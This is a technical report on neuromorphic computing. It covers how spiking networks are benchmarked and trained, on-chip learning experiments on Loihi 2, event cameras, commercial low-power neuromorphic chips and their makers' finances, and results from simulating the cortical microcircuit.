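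Two of its first results fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. On the spoken words, the conventional network performed 7.85 million multiply-accumulates in a single pass. The spiking network performed 365,000 additions per step but needed 200 steps, or 73 million additions in total. That is 9.3 additions for each multiply-accumulate, too many to save energy even by Horowitz's figures. The spiking network was also less accurate on the words it had learned first, at 93.5% against 97.1%. Yik and colleagues point out that it could still be useful for continuous listening, where it would process new sound every 5 milliseconds. In predicting one monkey's movements, the spiking network matched the conventional one while using 276 additions per prediction instead of 3,836 multiply-accumulates. Only 0.3% of its neurons fired at a typical step.

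The NeuroBench researchers acknowledge that these counts leave out neuron updates and data preparation. Timcheck and colleagues add that the counts also leave out communication. NeuroBench's second track, for complete systems, addresses some of these omissions by requiring measurements of time and power on real hardware, including data preparation. Its two tasks are recognising a place from its background sound and solving a type of optimisation problem.

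A fair comparison requires the two systems to be equally accurate, since a less accurate network can usually be smaller whether or not it uses spikes. In NeuroBench's object detection task, a partly spiking network used about a sixth as many operations as the conventional one but scored 0.271, compared with 0.429. NeuroBench's system track groups results by accuracy instead of setting a minimum.

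The conventional system also has to be well optimised, using low-precision numbers and skipping zeros where the hardware allows. Ideally, both chips come from the same manufacturing generation. In NeuroBench's optimisation test, Loihi 2 used 37 times less power than a desktop processor, but that processor dates from 2017 and uses Intel's 14 nm process, which is much older than Loihi 2's. The desktop processor also found better solutions when given ten seconds or more.

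Power measurements should cover the whole system. For the background-sound task, the researchers compared SynSense's Xylo chip with a small Arduino computer at almost the same accuracy, about 80%. They measured the entire Arduino board but only the chip on the Xylo side. To reduce the effect of this difference, they subtracted idle power from both, and found that the Arduino used 33 times as much energy per inference as Xylo. With idle power included, their figures give a ratio of about 78, because the Arduino board uses most of its power even when idle. Xylo's advantage is large either way, but a headline would probably omit whether idle power was counted.

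For GPUs, one also needs to know the batch size (the number of inputs the chip processes together), because a larger batch spreads the energy for fetching weights over more inputs. SpiNNcloud's claimed 18-fold saving probably comes from a test with one input at a time.

In 2026 NeuroBench is a common reference point but not yet a universal standard. Intel's efficiency figure for Hala Point and SpiNNcloud's claim are not NeuroBench results. None of the four workloads in the 2025 study of bottlenecks is among NeuroBench's six main tasks, even though the two papers have the same first author. In January 2026, Timcheck and colleagues reported that researchers were still calling for clear benchmarks on important real-world tasks.

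## How spiking networks are trained

A spiking network needs good weights to compete with a conventional network at equal accuracy, and those weights are harder to find. Conventional networks learn by backpropagation. Training software runs the network on an example, measures the error, and works backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much a small change in each weight would change the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples.

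Backpropagation uses the chain rule to multiply slopes, but a spiking neuron's output has no useful slope. The output S is 1 if the neuron's state V reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. If the threshold is 1 and V rises from 0.50 to 0.51, S stays at 0, so the slope is zero. The slope is also zero above the threshold and infinite at it. A single zero in the chain makes the error signal zero for everything before it, so a silent neuron never learns to fire. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) calls this the dead neuron problem.

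Backpropagation can't train a spiking network directly because a neuron either spikes or doesn't, so its output has no useful slope. Researchers have tried four ways around this. They train a conventional network and convert it to a spiking one, substitute an artificial slope for the real one, differentiate the timing of spikes instead of their presence, or replace backpropagation with learning rules that work locally at each synapse.

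### Converting a trained network

In conversion, developers train a conventional network on a GPU, without spikes, and then copy its weights into a spiking network. Each spiking neuron's firing rate represents the number that the corresponding unit in the original network would have output.

Suppose that number is 0.3. The spiking neuron receives 0.3 at every step, has a threshold of 1 and no leak, and subtracts 1 from V when it fires. It fires at steps 4, 7 and 10, and three spikes in ten steps represent 0.3 exactly. After four steps, it has fired once, which represents 0.25. If V returned to zero after each spike, the neuron would lose any excess above the threshold, and its firing rate would stay near 0.25 however long it ran.

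A neuron can produce only T + 1 different spike counts over T steps, so the rounding error shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The survey *NeuroTrain* (Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues, 2026) describes two further errors. A neuron cannot fire more than once per step, which cuts off large values, and spikes reach the deeper layers at irregular intervals. One early conversion of a deep network for ImageNet needed about 2,500 steps.

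Later methods train the conventional network with outputs rounded to values that spikes can represent. Some accuracy can still be lost. In a comparison in *A New Perspective on ANN-to-SNN Conversion* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one such network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.29% to 72.85% after conversion with 64 steps. *Reducing ANN-SNN Conversion Error via Residual Membrane Potential Alignment* (2026) reports 78.12% accuracy with six steps for a vision transformer, an image network with the same basic architecture as today's language models.

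Gu and colleagues need only two steps. Their large vision transformer scored 84.88% before conversion and 84.89% after it. But each of their "spikes" is a three-bit number, which they read directly from the binary form of the original value. For 1.4, the first step sends 1.25 and the second adds 0.15625, for a total of 1.40625. This is close to ordinary rounding, and the information sent between layers falls only from 16 bits per value to 13. The result therefore gives little evidence about on/off spikes. The researchers also calculate that their multiplication uses 13.4% of the energy of a 32-bit one, but they ran the experiments on a GPU and have not built the circuit.

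### Surrogate gradients

The most common way to train a spiking network directly is to keep the real spike when running the network forward and use an artificial slope, called a surrogate gradient, when working backwards. The surrogate gradient is largest near the threshold, where a small change in the membrane potential V could determine whether the neuron fires. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) is the standard introduction to this method.

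The neuron that detected coincidences earlier can serve as an example. It has a threshold of 1, keeps 0.9 of V at each step, and has two synapses with weights 0.8 and 0.3. The stronger synapse receives a spike at step 1 and the weaker one at step 3, so at step 3

V = 0.9² × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.948

and the neuron does not fire. Suppose it should have. One update then goes as follows:

1. Define the error as ½(S − 1)². With S = 0, its slope with respect to S is −1.
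2. The true slope of S with respect to V is 0. Replace it with a simple surrogate that equals 1 whenever V is within 0.5 of the threshold, and 0 elsewhere.
3. The slope of V is 0.81 with respect to the first weight, whose spike has leaked for two steps, and 1 with respect to the second.
4. Multiply the three slopes. This gives −0.81 for the first weight and −1 for the second.
5. Move each weight against its slope, with a learning rate of 0.1. The weights become 0.881 and 0.400.

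With the new weights, V reaches 1.11 and the neuron fires. If V had been 0.4 before the update, it would have been outside the surrogate's window and the weights would not have changed. A third synapse that had received no spike would also have kept its old weight, because its factor in step 3 would have been zero.

Surrogate gradients have a weaker mathematical basis than ordinary backpropagation. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) shows that they are generally not the slopes of any error function, so following them is not guaranteed to reduce the error. They are better justified for neurons that fire at random, with a probability that rises smoothly with V. According to Caviglia and colleagues, the method usually works in practice whatever the surrogate's exact shape. But in *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for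 Language Modeling* (2026), changing one surrogate lowered a network's average score on language tasks from 65.7% to 40.4%.

Surrogate gradients have made spiking networks much more accurate. On ImageNet, *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026) cites 74.81% accuracy for an early spiking transformer with four time steps and more than 80% for later ones. Kang, Kweon and colleagues acknowledge in *A2SG* (2026) that spiking networks still trail conventional ones.

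The main drawback is memory use. A neuron's membrane potential, V, depends on its value at the previous step, so the software has to apply the chain rule backwards through time as well as through the layers. This method, called backpropagation through time, normally requires storing every neuron's state at every step until the backward pass.

Pagkalos and Poirazi (2026), in *Decoupling the clocks of learning and computing in spiking neural networks*, compared backpropagation through time with their own method, ChronoProp. They first measure how many spikes a neuron fires at different input currents, then use the slope of the resulting curve for training, so they need to store only one spike count per neuron for each window of time. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits over 2,000 steps, backpropagation through time used 21.7 times as much memory as ChronoProp and took about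 three times as long.

Longer chains are also less stable. The two researchers tested recurrent networks, whose neurons can feed back into one another, on the Spiking Heidelberg Digits, a set of spoken German and English digits encoded as spikes. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, ChronoProp reached 80.07% and backpropagation through time reached 63.60%. But in networks without feedback and with steps of 1 millisecond, backpropagation through time did better, reaching 73.95% compared with 67.46% for ChronoProp.

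### Exact gradients from spike times

Changing a weight can make a spike appear or disappear abruptly, but it usually shifts the spike's timing smoothly. Suppose a neuron's membrane potential V rises in proportion to a weight w and to time t, so that V = wt, and the threshold is 1. The neuron fires at t = 1/w. At w = 0.5 it fires at t = 2, and raising w to 0.51 makes it fire earlier, at about t = 1.96. The derivative of the firing time with respect to w is −1/w², or −4 at w = 0.5, so training can use it directly without a surrogate gradient.

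EventProp extends this idea to whole networks. *Event-Based Backpropagation can compute Exact Gradients for Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) introduced the method and tested it on simple tasks, including handwritten digits. The backward pass resembles a spiking network running in reverse. Error signals evolve smoothly inside each neuron and pass between neurons only at the times of the original spikes, so software has to store a neuron's state only at its spikes. A neuron that fires 14 times in a one-second recording needs 14 stored states, compared with 1,000 for backpropagation through time with one-millisecond steps.

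Eventprop's gradient is exact only for existing spikes. It doesn't capture whether a slightly larger weight would create a new spike, so silent neurons remain a problem. *Loss shaping enhances exact gradient learning with Eventprop in spiking neural networks* (2022) applied the method to harder speech tasks and changed the loss function to help it learn.

In *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2*, Meszaros, Knight and colleagues (2025) also trained the delay of each synapse, which determines how long a spike takes to arrive. On the Heidelberg digits, learning delays raised the accuracy of a network without feedback from 72.1% to 86.9%. Their best network, which had both feedback and delays, averaged 88.8%. Training with surrogate gradients has still produced a higher accuracy, 95.07%, for a network with learned delays listed in the table of *Delays in Spiking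 Neural Networks* (2025).

EventProp can run on a neuromorphic chip, at least on a small scale. *SpiNNaker2* (2024) describes a demonstration in which cores sent spikes to one another in the forward pass and returned error signals along the same connections in the backward pass. The network had only one hidden layer between input and output.

### Learning rules that work at each synapse

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the rule built into the first BrainScaleS, needs neither an error nor a backward pass. If the receiving neuron fires a time d after the sending one, the weight changes by roughly

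Δw = A exp(−d/τ)

where A sets the size of the change and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows. If the order is reversed, the weight falls by a similar amount. The chip needs only a decaying trace of each neuron's recent spikes, which is why designers can build this rule into hardware.

Caviglia and colleagues cite a two-layer network that reached 95% on handwritten digits with this rule, without using labels to train its features. Its neurons inhibited one another, so that each specialised in different shapes. Deeper versions reached 98.4%, but the rule seems to work only up to about five layers. It also does much worse than surrogate gradients on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The rule makes neurons respond to common patterns, whether or not these help with the task, and it sends no signal back to an early layer when that layer's features cause mistakes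 in later layers.

Three-factor rules add such a signal:

Δw = η × M × e

Here η is the learning rate, e is an eligibility trace that records recent activity at the synapse, and M is a reward or an error. Because the trace fades slowly, a reward that arrives late can still strengthen the synapses that were active beforehand. But a single M for all synapses, like the first Loihi's reward signal, cannot provide a separate error for each neuron.

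E-prop gives each neuron its own signal and chooses the trace so that the result approximates backpropagation through time. For a simple leaky neuron j that receives spikes from neuron i, the equations are

x̄ᵢ[t] = a x̄ᵢ[t−1] + xᵢ[t]

eⱼᵢ[t] = ψⱼ[t] × x̄ᵢ[t]

Δwⱼᵢ = −η × the sum over t of Lⱼ[t] × eⱼᵢ[t]

The input xᵢ is 1 when neuron i spikes and 0 otherwise, and x̄ᵢ is a record of those spikes that fades over time. The factor a is the fraction of V that remains after each step, ψⱼ is the surrogate slope, and Lⱼ is the error signal for neuron j.

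In the example worked by hand, the first synapse's record is 1 at step 1, 0.9 at step 2 and 0.81 at step 3. The second synapse's record is 1 at step 3. With ψ = 1, L = −1 at step 3 and η = 0.1, the weights rise by 0.081 and 0.1, as before, but this time the calculation runs forward with the network and doesn't require storing the earlier steps.

The two methods differ in larger networks, where a spike from neuron j may excite neuron k, which may later send a spike back to j. *A Scalable Hybrid Training Approach for Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) explains that e-prop ignores such effects through other neurons. In return, its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the recording, although it may need a trace for every synapse. According to Caviglia and colleagues, e-prop learned to weigh evidence over hundreds of steps, provided its neurons had a slowly changing internal state.

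E-prop is local in time but not in space, because the output error still has to reach every hidden neuron. Some newer rules avoid this by giving each layer its own small classifier, or by sending each layer the correct answer through fixed random connections. *Traces Propagation* (2025) presents a fully local rule of this kind, which Caviglia and colleagues list among the few that work in deep image networks. They still consider the main practical problem for local rules to be keeping accuracy high in deeper networks and on harder tasks.

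### Why GPUs do most of the training

Most developers train a spiking network on a GPU and then copy it to the chip. Meszaros and colleagues trained theirs with 32-bit weights, rounded the weights to 8-bit whole numbers, and limited the delays to the 62 steps that Loihi 2 allows. Their best network for the Heidelberg digits scored 90.9% on the chip, compared with an average of 88.8% on the GPU. The chip figure comes from a single trained network, so the apparent gain is probably due to chance. The limit on delays mattered more, because networks without it scored about five percentage points higher.

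A neuromorphic chip rarely has enough memory for backpropagation through time, which requires storing the network's state at every step. If a network used all of Loihi 2's one million neurons for 1,000 steps, storing one byte per neuron per step would take a gigabyte, about 60 times the chip's entire memory for synapses. A GPU can keep this history in its external memory. It can also train on many examples at once, which helps explain why e-prop took 500 hours on SpiNNaker2 and two hours on a GPU.

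Low-precision weights are a further obstacle to training on the chip, even though they work well in a finished network. If an 8-bit weight covers the range from −1 to 1, its smallest change is about 0.008. Training often requires much smaller changes, which ordinary rounding would erase. GPU software can keep a more precise copy of each weight and add the small changes to that. A chip can instead round at random, so that a change of 0.0008 moves the weight by one step about one time in ten. This makes learning noisier.

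Backpropagation on a chip is still possible. *All On-Board* (Nesbit, Michel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 demonstration in which it ran entirely on the first Loihi. Local rules suit the hardware better, but none has matched backpropagation on large tasks.

### What chips have learned on their own

On-chip learning has worked best when only a small part of the system changes. In *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a Loihi 2 chip to recognise 40 kinds of object from videos presented once and in order. A conventional network, trained beforehand and then kept fixed, turned each image into 1,280 numbers. The chip compared these numbers with stored examples, called prototypes, and added a new prototype when none matched or when it misclassified the object.

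After training on 25 videos of each object, Loihi 2 was 90.0% accurate, according to the study's October 2026 version. A conventional method that kept retraining on old examples reached 90.8%, and a more elaborate statistical method reached 96.2%. Loihi 2 used 0.05 millijoules for each prediction and update. The same basic method used 3.52 millijoules, about 70 times as much, on the ordinary processor of an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots.

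These figures exclude the energy used by the network that processed the images. Even an efficient version of that network used 6.7 millijoules per image on the Jetson's GPU, not counting idle power, while the learning method that replayed old examples used 3.1. Eliminating the energy for learning would therefore save only about a third of the total.

The chip's learning was also simpler than the full method, which ran only in simulation. The chip stored each prototype once and never adjusted it, so it needed about twice as many prototypes. Only one neuron had to learn from each image, but Loihi 2's learning engine still read the synapses of all the neurons, so restricting learning to that neuron saved no time.

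### Balancing a pole on Loihi 2

In September 2026 Nesbit and colleagues put an entire learning problem on Loihi 2, including the simulated world. The task was CartPole, in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The team wrote the physics as a program for a single neuron. Because the chip has no instructions for sines and cosines, they approximated them with simpler formulas.

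The chip learned by Q-learning, which stores an estimate of future reward, Q, for each action in each situation. The researchers divided the pole's angle into six ranges and its speed of rotation into twelve, which gives 72 situations. With two possible pushes, the chip had to learn 144 numbers. While the pole stays up, the rule is

Q ← Q + (α/8) × (8 + 0.99 Q′ − Q)

Here α is the learning rate, 8 is the reward, and Q′ is the best estimate for the next situation. If Q is 40, Q′ is 48 and α is 1, Q rises by 1.94. As the program improves, α falls to 0.1, and in the same case Q should rise by only 0.19, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit weight can store.

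A chain of nine neurons fires in a loop to keep the steps of the calculation in order. These steps include updating the cart, looking up the two estimates, choosing a push, calculating the change and writing it into the weights. The programs chose some pushes at random to explore, especially early on.

The team trained 1,000 programs on Loihi 2 and 1,000 on a laptop processor, 100 for each of ten training lengths. A program passed if it kept the pole up for an average of at least 195 steps out of 200. The best success rate was 36% on Loihi 2 and 62% on the laptop. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the chip's lower precision and poorer random numbers.

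They report that Loihi 2 was over 1,000 times more energy-efficient. This counts only dynamic energy, the extra energy a device uses when it is working:

| Energy per training step (microjoules) | Loihi 2 | Laptop processor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 1.32 | 1,948 | About 1,480 |
| Total | 104.75 | 7,024 | About 67 |

Most of Loihi 2's total power went to the conventional processor cores on its board, even though they did almost nothing. A larger task might spread that power over more work, but a robot's battery would still have to supply it.

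The laptop was also a weak baseline. It took 163 microseconds per step, or about 360,000 clock cycles, to simulate one cart and update a small table. At the same power, it would match Loihi 2's total energy if each step took 2.4 microseconds, or about 5,300 cycles, which a well-written program could probably achieve easily.

Nesbit and colleagues chose CartPole to find out whether the whole learning loop could run on the chip, and they acknowledge that it is not a demanding test of control. Their table holds only 144 numbers, while Loihi 2 has room for about 17 million 8-bit weights. Each number belongs to one situation and one action, so the chip can calculate its error directly, which avoids the hardest part of training. A table cannot cover every possible camera image, and a network that could handle them would need hidden layers, whose errors are much harder to calculate on the chip.

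## Event cameras and commercial low-power chips

Companies sell neuromorphic technology mainly for devices that must monitor images or sound continuously on very little power. Their products are event cameras, whose pixels signal changes in brightness instead of sending full pictures, and small processors that detect patterns in these signals or in sound. These products rarely require on-chip learning.

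### How an event pixel works

Mahowald's silicon retina compared each pixel with its neighbours. A pixel in an event camera compares the current brightness with its own past. It works with L, the logarithm of the brightness, and stores the value that L had at its last event. *Event-Based Vision in Space* (2026) gives the condition for a new event:

L(now) − L(last event) = p × C

Here C is a fixed threshold, and p is +1 if the pixel has become brighter and −1 if it has become darker. The event consists of the pixel's two coordinates, the time and p. The pixel then stores the new value of L and waits for the next change.

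Suppose C is 0.2 and the brightness rises from 100 to 150. Its natural logarithm rises by 0.41, so the pixel sends two "up" events. If the brightness then falls to 110, the pixel sends one "down" event. A computer that knew the starting value could add up the three events and estimate the final brightness at 122, close to the actual 110. Without the starting value, it could not estimate the brightness, because a rise from 10,000 to 15,000 produces the same two events as a rise from 100 to 150.

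Like event cameras, Intel's sigma-delta networks on Loihi 2 send data only when a signal changes enough, but the camera does this filtering in the sensor, before the data reaches any network.

### How much data an event camera sends

An ordinary camera with a million pixels, one byte per pixel and 30 frames a second always sends 30 megabytes a second, while an event camera's data rate depends on the scene. The table assumes a million pixels, eight bytes per event, and one false event per pixel every ten seconds from noise.

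| Scene | Events per second | Megabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | 100,000 | 0.8 |
| An object changes 1% of the pixels 100 times a second each | 1.1 million | 8.8 |
| The camera turns and every pixel changes 50 times a second | About 50 million | About 400 |

In the still scene, the event camera sends about 38 times less data than the ordinary one, but it sends 13 times more when it turns. *Hardware, Algorithms, and Applications of the Neuromorphic Vision Sensor* (2025) reports a maximum saving of about 100 times. At the other extreme, *E-CHUM* (2025) gives event rates of up to around a billion a second on some hardware, which would be eight gigabytes a second at eight bytes per event. If the aim is to save data, an event camera is therefore better suited to a fixed position overlooking a mostly empty scene than to a moving vehicle.

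Speed is the better reason to use an event camera on a vehicle. An ordinary camera would need 1,000 frames a second to time a change to the nearest millisecond, and would then send 1,000 megabytes a second. Event cameras typically time each change to a microsecond, though the event takes longer than that to arrive. *Event-based Vision* (2019), a survey of the field, gives a delay of about 10 microseconds on a laboratory bench and less than a millisecond in real use, while the 2025 review puts it at up to a few milliseconds. An ordinary camera running at 30 frames a second can take 33 milliseconds to begin its next picture, and a car on a motorway travels about a metre in that time.

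Event cameras also cope well with scenes that have both very bright and very dark areas. Good ordinary cameras have a dynamic range of about 60 decibels, meaning the brightest light they can record is 1,000 times as strong as the faintest. Event cameras exceed 120 decibels, or a million to one. An ordinary camera's pixels normally share one exposure time, so a setting that suits a tunnel will overexpose the daylight at its end. Event pixels have no shared exposure, and each responds to the logarithm of the light's intensity, which compresses the range it has to handle.

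### Noise, flicker and missing brightness

A motionless event camera cannot distinguish a black wall from a white one, since neither produces events. This makes it a poor choice for reading a sign or recognising a parked car. Some sensors, such as iniVation's DAVIS, also record ordinary frames to get around this. *Generalized Event Cameras* (2024) proposes having each pixel send a brightness value, not just "up" or "down", when it detects a change. Most event sensors also lack colour, though *A Label-Free and Non-Monotonic Metric for Evaluating Denoising in Event Cameras* (2024) mentions a design with separate red, green, blue and white channels.

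Noise is worst in the dark, where the random arrival of photons causes large relative changes in brightness. *High Throughput Event Filtering* (2025) reports that false events can make up a significant share of the data in very dark scenes, and that the noise changes as the sensor warms up. A wide dynamic range therefore does not mean that the camera works equally well in very dark and very bright scenes.

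Artificial light also causes trouble, because many lamps flicker at twice the frequency of the mains, usually too fast for people to notice. If a lamp's brightness rises from 80 to 120 and falls back 100 times a second, a pixel with the threshold used earlier sends two up events and two down events per cycle, or 400 events a second. A million such pixels would send eight times as many events as the turning camera in the table, even if nothing in the room moved. The events are regular enough that *"Seeing" Electric Network Frequency from Events* (2023) uses event recordings to measure the frequency of the electricity supply.

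### The companies that make event cameras

Prophesee, in Paris, is the best-known maker of event cameras. It developed the high-definition IMX636 sensor with Sony, and other companies build it into products, including a camera module from CenturyArks. The German company IDS sells industrial cameras with Prophesee sensors, and Prophesee also lists a wearable eye tracker by 7invensun. Prophesee's customers have used the sensors for driver assistance, factory inspection, satellite tracking and table-tennis robots.

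Even so, Prophesee filed for insolvency in October 2024, after raising 126 million euros, and entered court-supervised recovery, according to Image Sensors World's *Prophesee files for insolvency* (2025). It blamed a delay in its next round of funding and kept operating. Prophesee (2025) replaced its co-founder and chief executive, Luca Verre, with Jean Ferré that December. In Image Sensors World's *EETimes Prophesee article* (2026), Ferré says the company had the sensor and the software but probably lacked scale and proof of value.

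Prophesee, which once aimed its technology mostly at smartphone cameras, is now turning to defence and security. In June 2026, Prophesee (2026) announced that it had raised 20 million euros, and launched Mantara, a camera system that detects and tracks drones. This is a sensible use of the sensor because small drones move fast, change direction sharply and may give off little heat or sound. The company also ended its free, open-source software, OpenEB, in favour of its own new platform, which may disappoint researchers who depended on OpenEB.

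iniVation, a Zurich company, no longer stands alone. By May 2024 SynSense, a maker of neuromorphic processors with offices in Chengdu and Zurich, had bought all its shares, as Greater Zurich Area, the region's business promotion agency, reported. The two had already worked together on eye tracking and on SynSense's Speck chip, according to Startupticker's *SynSense acquires iniVation to boost its market position*. By late 2025 iniVation was selling ordinary frame-based cameras alongside event cameras, and offering to combine them. Samsung has also developed event sensors, a small sideline for a company of its size.

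An event camera does not need a neuromorphic processor. Prophesee's starter kit, for example, plugs into a Raspberry Pi 5, an ordinary small computer. Software can collect the events from each few milliseconds into a picture and pass it to a conventional neural network, though this loses some of the precise timing. Sales of event cameras are therefore weak evidence of demand for spiking chips.

### Speck, Akida and Pulsar

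SynSense's Speck puts an event sensor and a spiking processor on one chip. The processor has 320,000 neurons, according to Biometric Update's *SynSense secures 10m to advance low power vision processing SoC*. Each event goes straight from the pixel to the neurons that cover that part of the image, and the chip has no global clock to keep the other circuits active.

The computation saved depends on how many events the sensor produces. Suppose the sensor has 128 × 128 pixels and the network's first layer has 16 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels. One event affects 9 × 16 = 144 neurons, so it causes 144 additions. If a moving hand produces 20,000 events a second, the layer does 2.9 million additions a second. A conventional network that applied the same filters to 30 full frames a second would do 71 million multiply-accumulates a second. The two networks would do the same number of operations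 at about 490,000 events a second.

*Spike-driven Large Language Model* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a static power of 0.42 milliwatts for Speck and a power draw of 0.7 to 15 milliwatts in typical vision tasks. A coin cell holding 0.7 watt-hours would last about six weeks at 0.7 milliwatts and two days at 15. If the lower figure includes static power, the chip draws more than half of it even when idle.

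BrainChip, an Australian-listed company, makes the Akida processors, which can run both spiking and conventional networks. In conventional networks, Akida treats every non-zero value as an event. Suppose a unit has inputs of 0, 3, 0, 0 and 1, with weights of 2, −1, 4, 6 and 5. The unit receives messages only for the 3 and the 1, so Akida calculates 3 × (−1) + 1 × 5 = 2. This takes two multiplications instead of five and gives the same answer as multiplying all five inputs.

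Akida therefore avoids the repeated spikes that often erase spiking networks' energy advantage, but the energy it saves depends entirely on how many zeros the network produces. In this respect it is much like any conventional accelerator that skips zeros. BrainChip (2026) reports that the current chip, the AKD1500, uses GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process and draws less than a watt. That limit is far above Speck's power draw, so the two chips are not close substitutes.

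Innatera introduced its Pulsar microcontroller in 2025. Peddie's *Neuromorphic, the other AI processor* describes it as an analog spiking network with digital control. In an analog network, as in BrainScaleS, a physical quantity such as a voltage holds each neuron's state. The digital side lets engineers connect the chip to ordinary electronics. Analog circuits also have device mismatch, which a company selling microcontrollers has to correct or tolerate in every unit, not just in a few laboratory machines. Peddie notes that public data on the newer companies' chips are limited, which makes Pulsar hard to judge.

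### How they compare with ordinary small chips

Spoken-keyword detection is a good shared test because the device has to listen all day and almost never hears the word. In a similar task, NeuroBench's background-sound test, SynSense's Xylo chip easily beat an Arduino, an ordinary microcontroller.

Small accelerators for conventional networks are much tougher competition for neuromorphic chips. MLPerf Tiny, a set of standard tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, now includes finding a wake word in continuous sound. Syntiant (2025), a Californian company, reports that its NDP120 led that test in September 2025 with both the lowest energy per inference and the highest throughput. The NDP120, a conventional accelerator that doesn't use spikes, was busy only about 2% of the time at 50 MHz, or for roughly a million clock cycles a second. So a conventional chip can also be idle most of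 the time if it finishes each piece of work quickly.

Syntiant said in December 2025 that its smaller NDP115 chip runs speech networks on 0.28 milliwatts. Speck uses more than that even when idle, though it also has to power an image sensor, and sound contains far less data than video. SynSense, BrainChip and Innatera do not appear to have published results on the MLPerf wake-word test. Until they do, it is unclear whether spikes would save power compared with a chip like Syntiant's, since Xylo's large lead was over an Arduino.

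### What the accounts show

BrainChip has to publish its accounts, so they offer the clearest view of demand. Stock Analysis' *BrainChip Holdings Ltd (BCHPY)* lists revenue of $5.07 million in 2022, $232,000 in 2023 and $398,000 in 2024. Revenue rose to $1.89 million in 2025, but the company lost $20.47 million that year, according to Quartr's *BrainChip (BRN) H2 2025 earnings summary*.

In the first half of 2026, BrainChip (2026) had revenue of $1,222,745 and a loss of $12.0 million. The revenue came from three sources:

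| Source | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for its designs | None | $613,826 |
| Development services | $1,004,395 | $498,557 |
| Products | $19,184 | $110,362 |

Products brought in only 9% of the total. A few large customers accounted for about 80% of all revenue, so gaining or losing one contract can greatly change the growth rate. The company received 2,000 AKD1500 chips in its first production batch and expects the full run to be slightly smaller than planned because too many chips were faulty. It had $20.3 million in cash at the end of June and had used $11.3 million on operations over six months. At that rate, the cash would last until about May 2027.

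The next chip, the AKD2500, seems to be late. When BrainChip reported its 2025 results, it expected prototypes in the third quarter of 2026. By August it planned to send the finished design to the factory in early December, and described this as on schedule.

BrainChip's accounts show that a company can manufacture a neuromorphic processor and find some buyers for it, but its accumulated losses have reached $231 million. The accounts don't support Peddie's stronger view that BrainChip and Innatera have shown the technology to be commercially viable. SynSense and Innatera do not appear to publish sales figures, so they may be doing better or worse than BrainChip.

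Makers of conventional low-power chips sell far more. Syntiant has shipped over 100 million processors, according to The Next Web's *Syntiant files for a US IPO*, and SiliconANGLE (2026) puts its revenue at $64.5 million in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Some of that revenue comes from a microphone business Syntiant bought in 2024. Syntiant, too, is losing money. FemtoAI (2026), whose "Sparse Processing Unit" is built around skipping zeros, says it shipped over 100,000 units in 2025, or 50 times BrainChip's first batch. There is a market for networks that run all day on tiny amounts of power, but neuromorphic companies have so far won little of it.

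BrainChip's and Prophesee's existing customers want devices for narrow jobs. BrainChip has licensed Akida for smart meters and is developing systems to classify radar and radio signals, while Prophesee wants to use its cameras to watch for drones over airports and power plants. Neither company claims in its 2026 reports and announcements that its products lead to general intelligence. BrainChip's most ambitious new product is Sequora, a processor design that other companies can license to run generative AI and process sensor data on the same device.

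## What the research machines have been used for

Researchers have used neuromorphic machines to simulate brains, solve optimisation and physics problems, and process signals from sensors and robots. These jobs suit the hardware for different reasons. A simulated brain is already a spiking network. In many optimisation and physics problems, each variable depends directly on only a few others, so a neuron can do its share of the computation using information from its neighbours. Sensors and robots produce data a little at a time and often need an answer within milliseconds.

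### The cortical microcircuit

The usual test of brain simulation is a model of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, that Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the tissue beneath one square millimetre of surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. That is about 3,900 synapses per neuron, far more than most neuromorphic chips have room for. The simulation normally advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

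*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects results from 2018 to 2023. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues set a new record in October 2026 (*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*). In the table, a speed of 1 means real time, and energy is the total energy used divided by the number of times a spike reached a synapse.

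| Year | Machine | Speed | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 0.05 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | Computer cluster, 12 nodes | 0.41 | 9.9 |
| 2018 | Nvidia V100 GPU | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, new software | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2022 | Two ordinary server nodes | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| 2023 | Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 3.7 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 programmable chips (FPGAs) | 20 | 0.048 |
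| 2026 | Four Graphcore chips | 22.7 | 0.013 |

SpiNNaker did badly at first because its designers had planned for steps of one millisecond and the software divided the work poorly among the cores. A year later, with better software on the same chips, it became the first machine to run the model in real time. GPUs ran it faster than real time in 2021, according to *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021), which reports doing the same on an ordinary server. Even in 2019, SpiNNaker did not use the least energy. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* cites a small Jetson GPU that used half as much, though it ran 25 times slower than real time.

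SpiNNaker's chips use an older 130 nm process, while the RTX 4090 uses a 5 nm one. Senk and colleagues found that SpiNNaker kept up with processors made with a process an order of magnitude finer, so its design seems well suited to the task. A modern version might outperform them, but Schöfmann and colleagues list no full-size result for SpiNNaker2 or Loihi 2.

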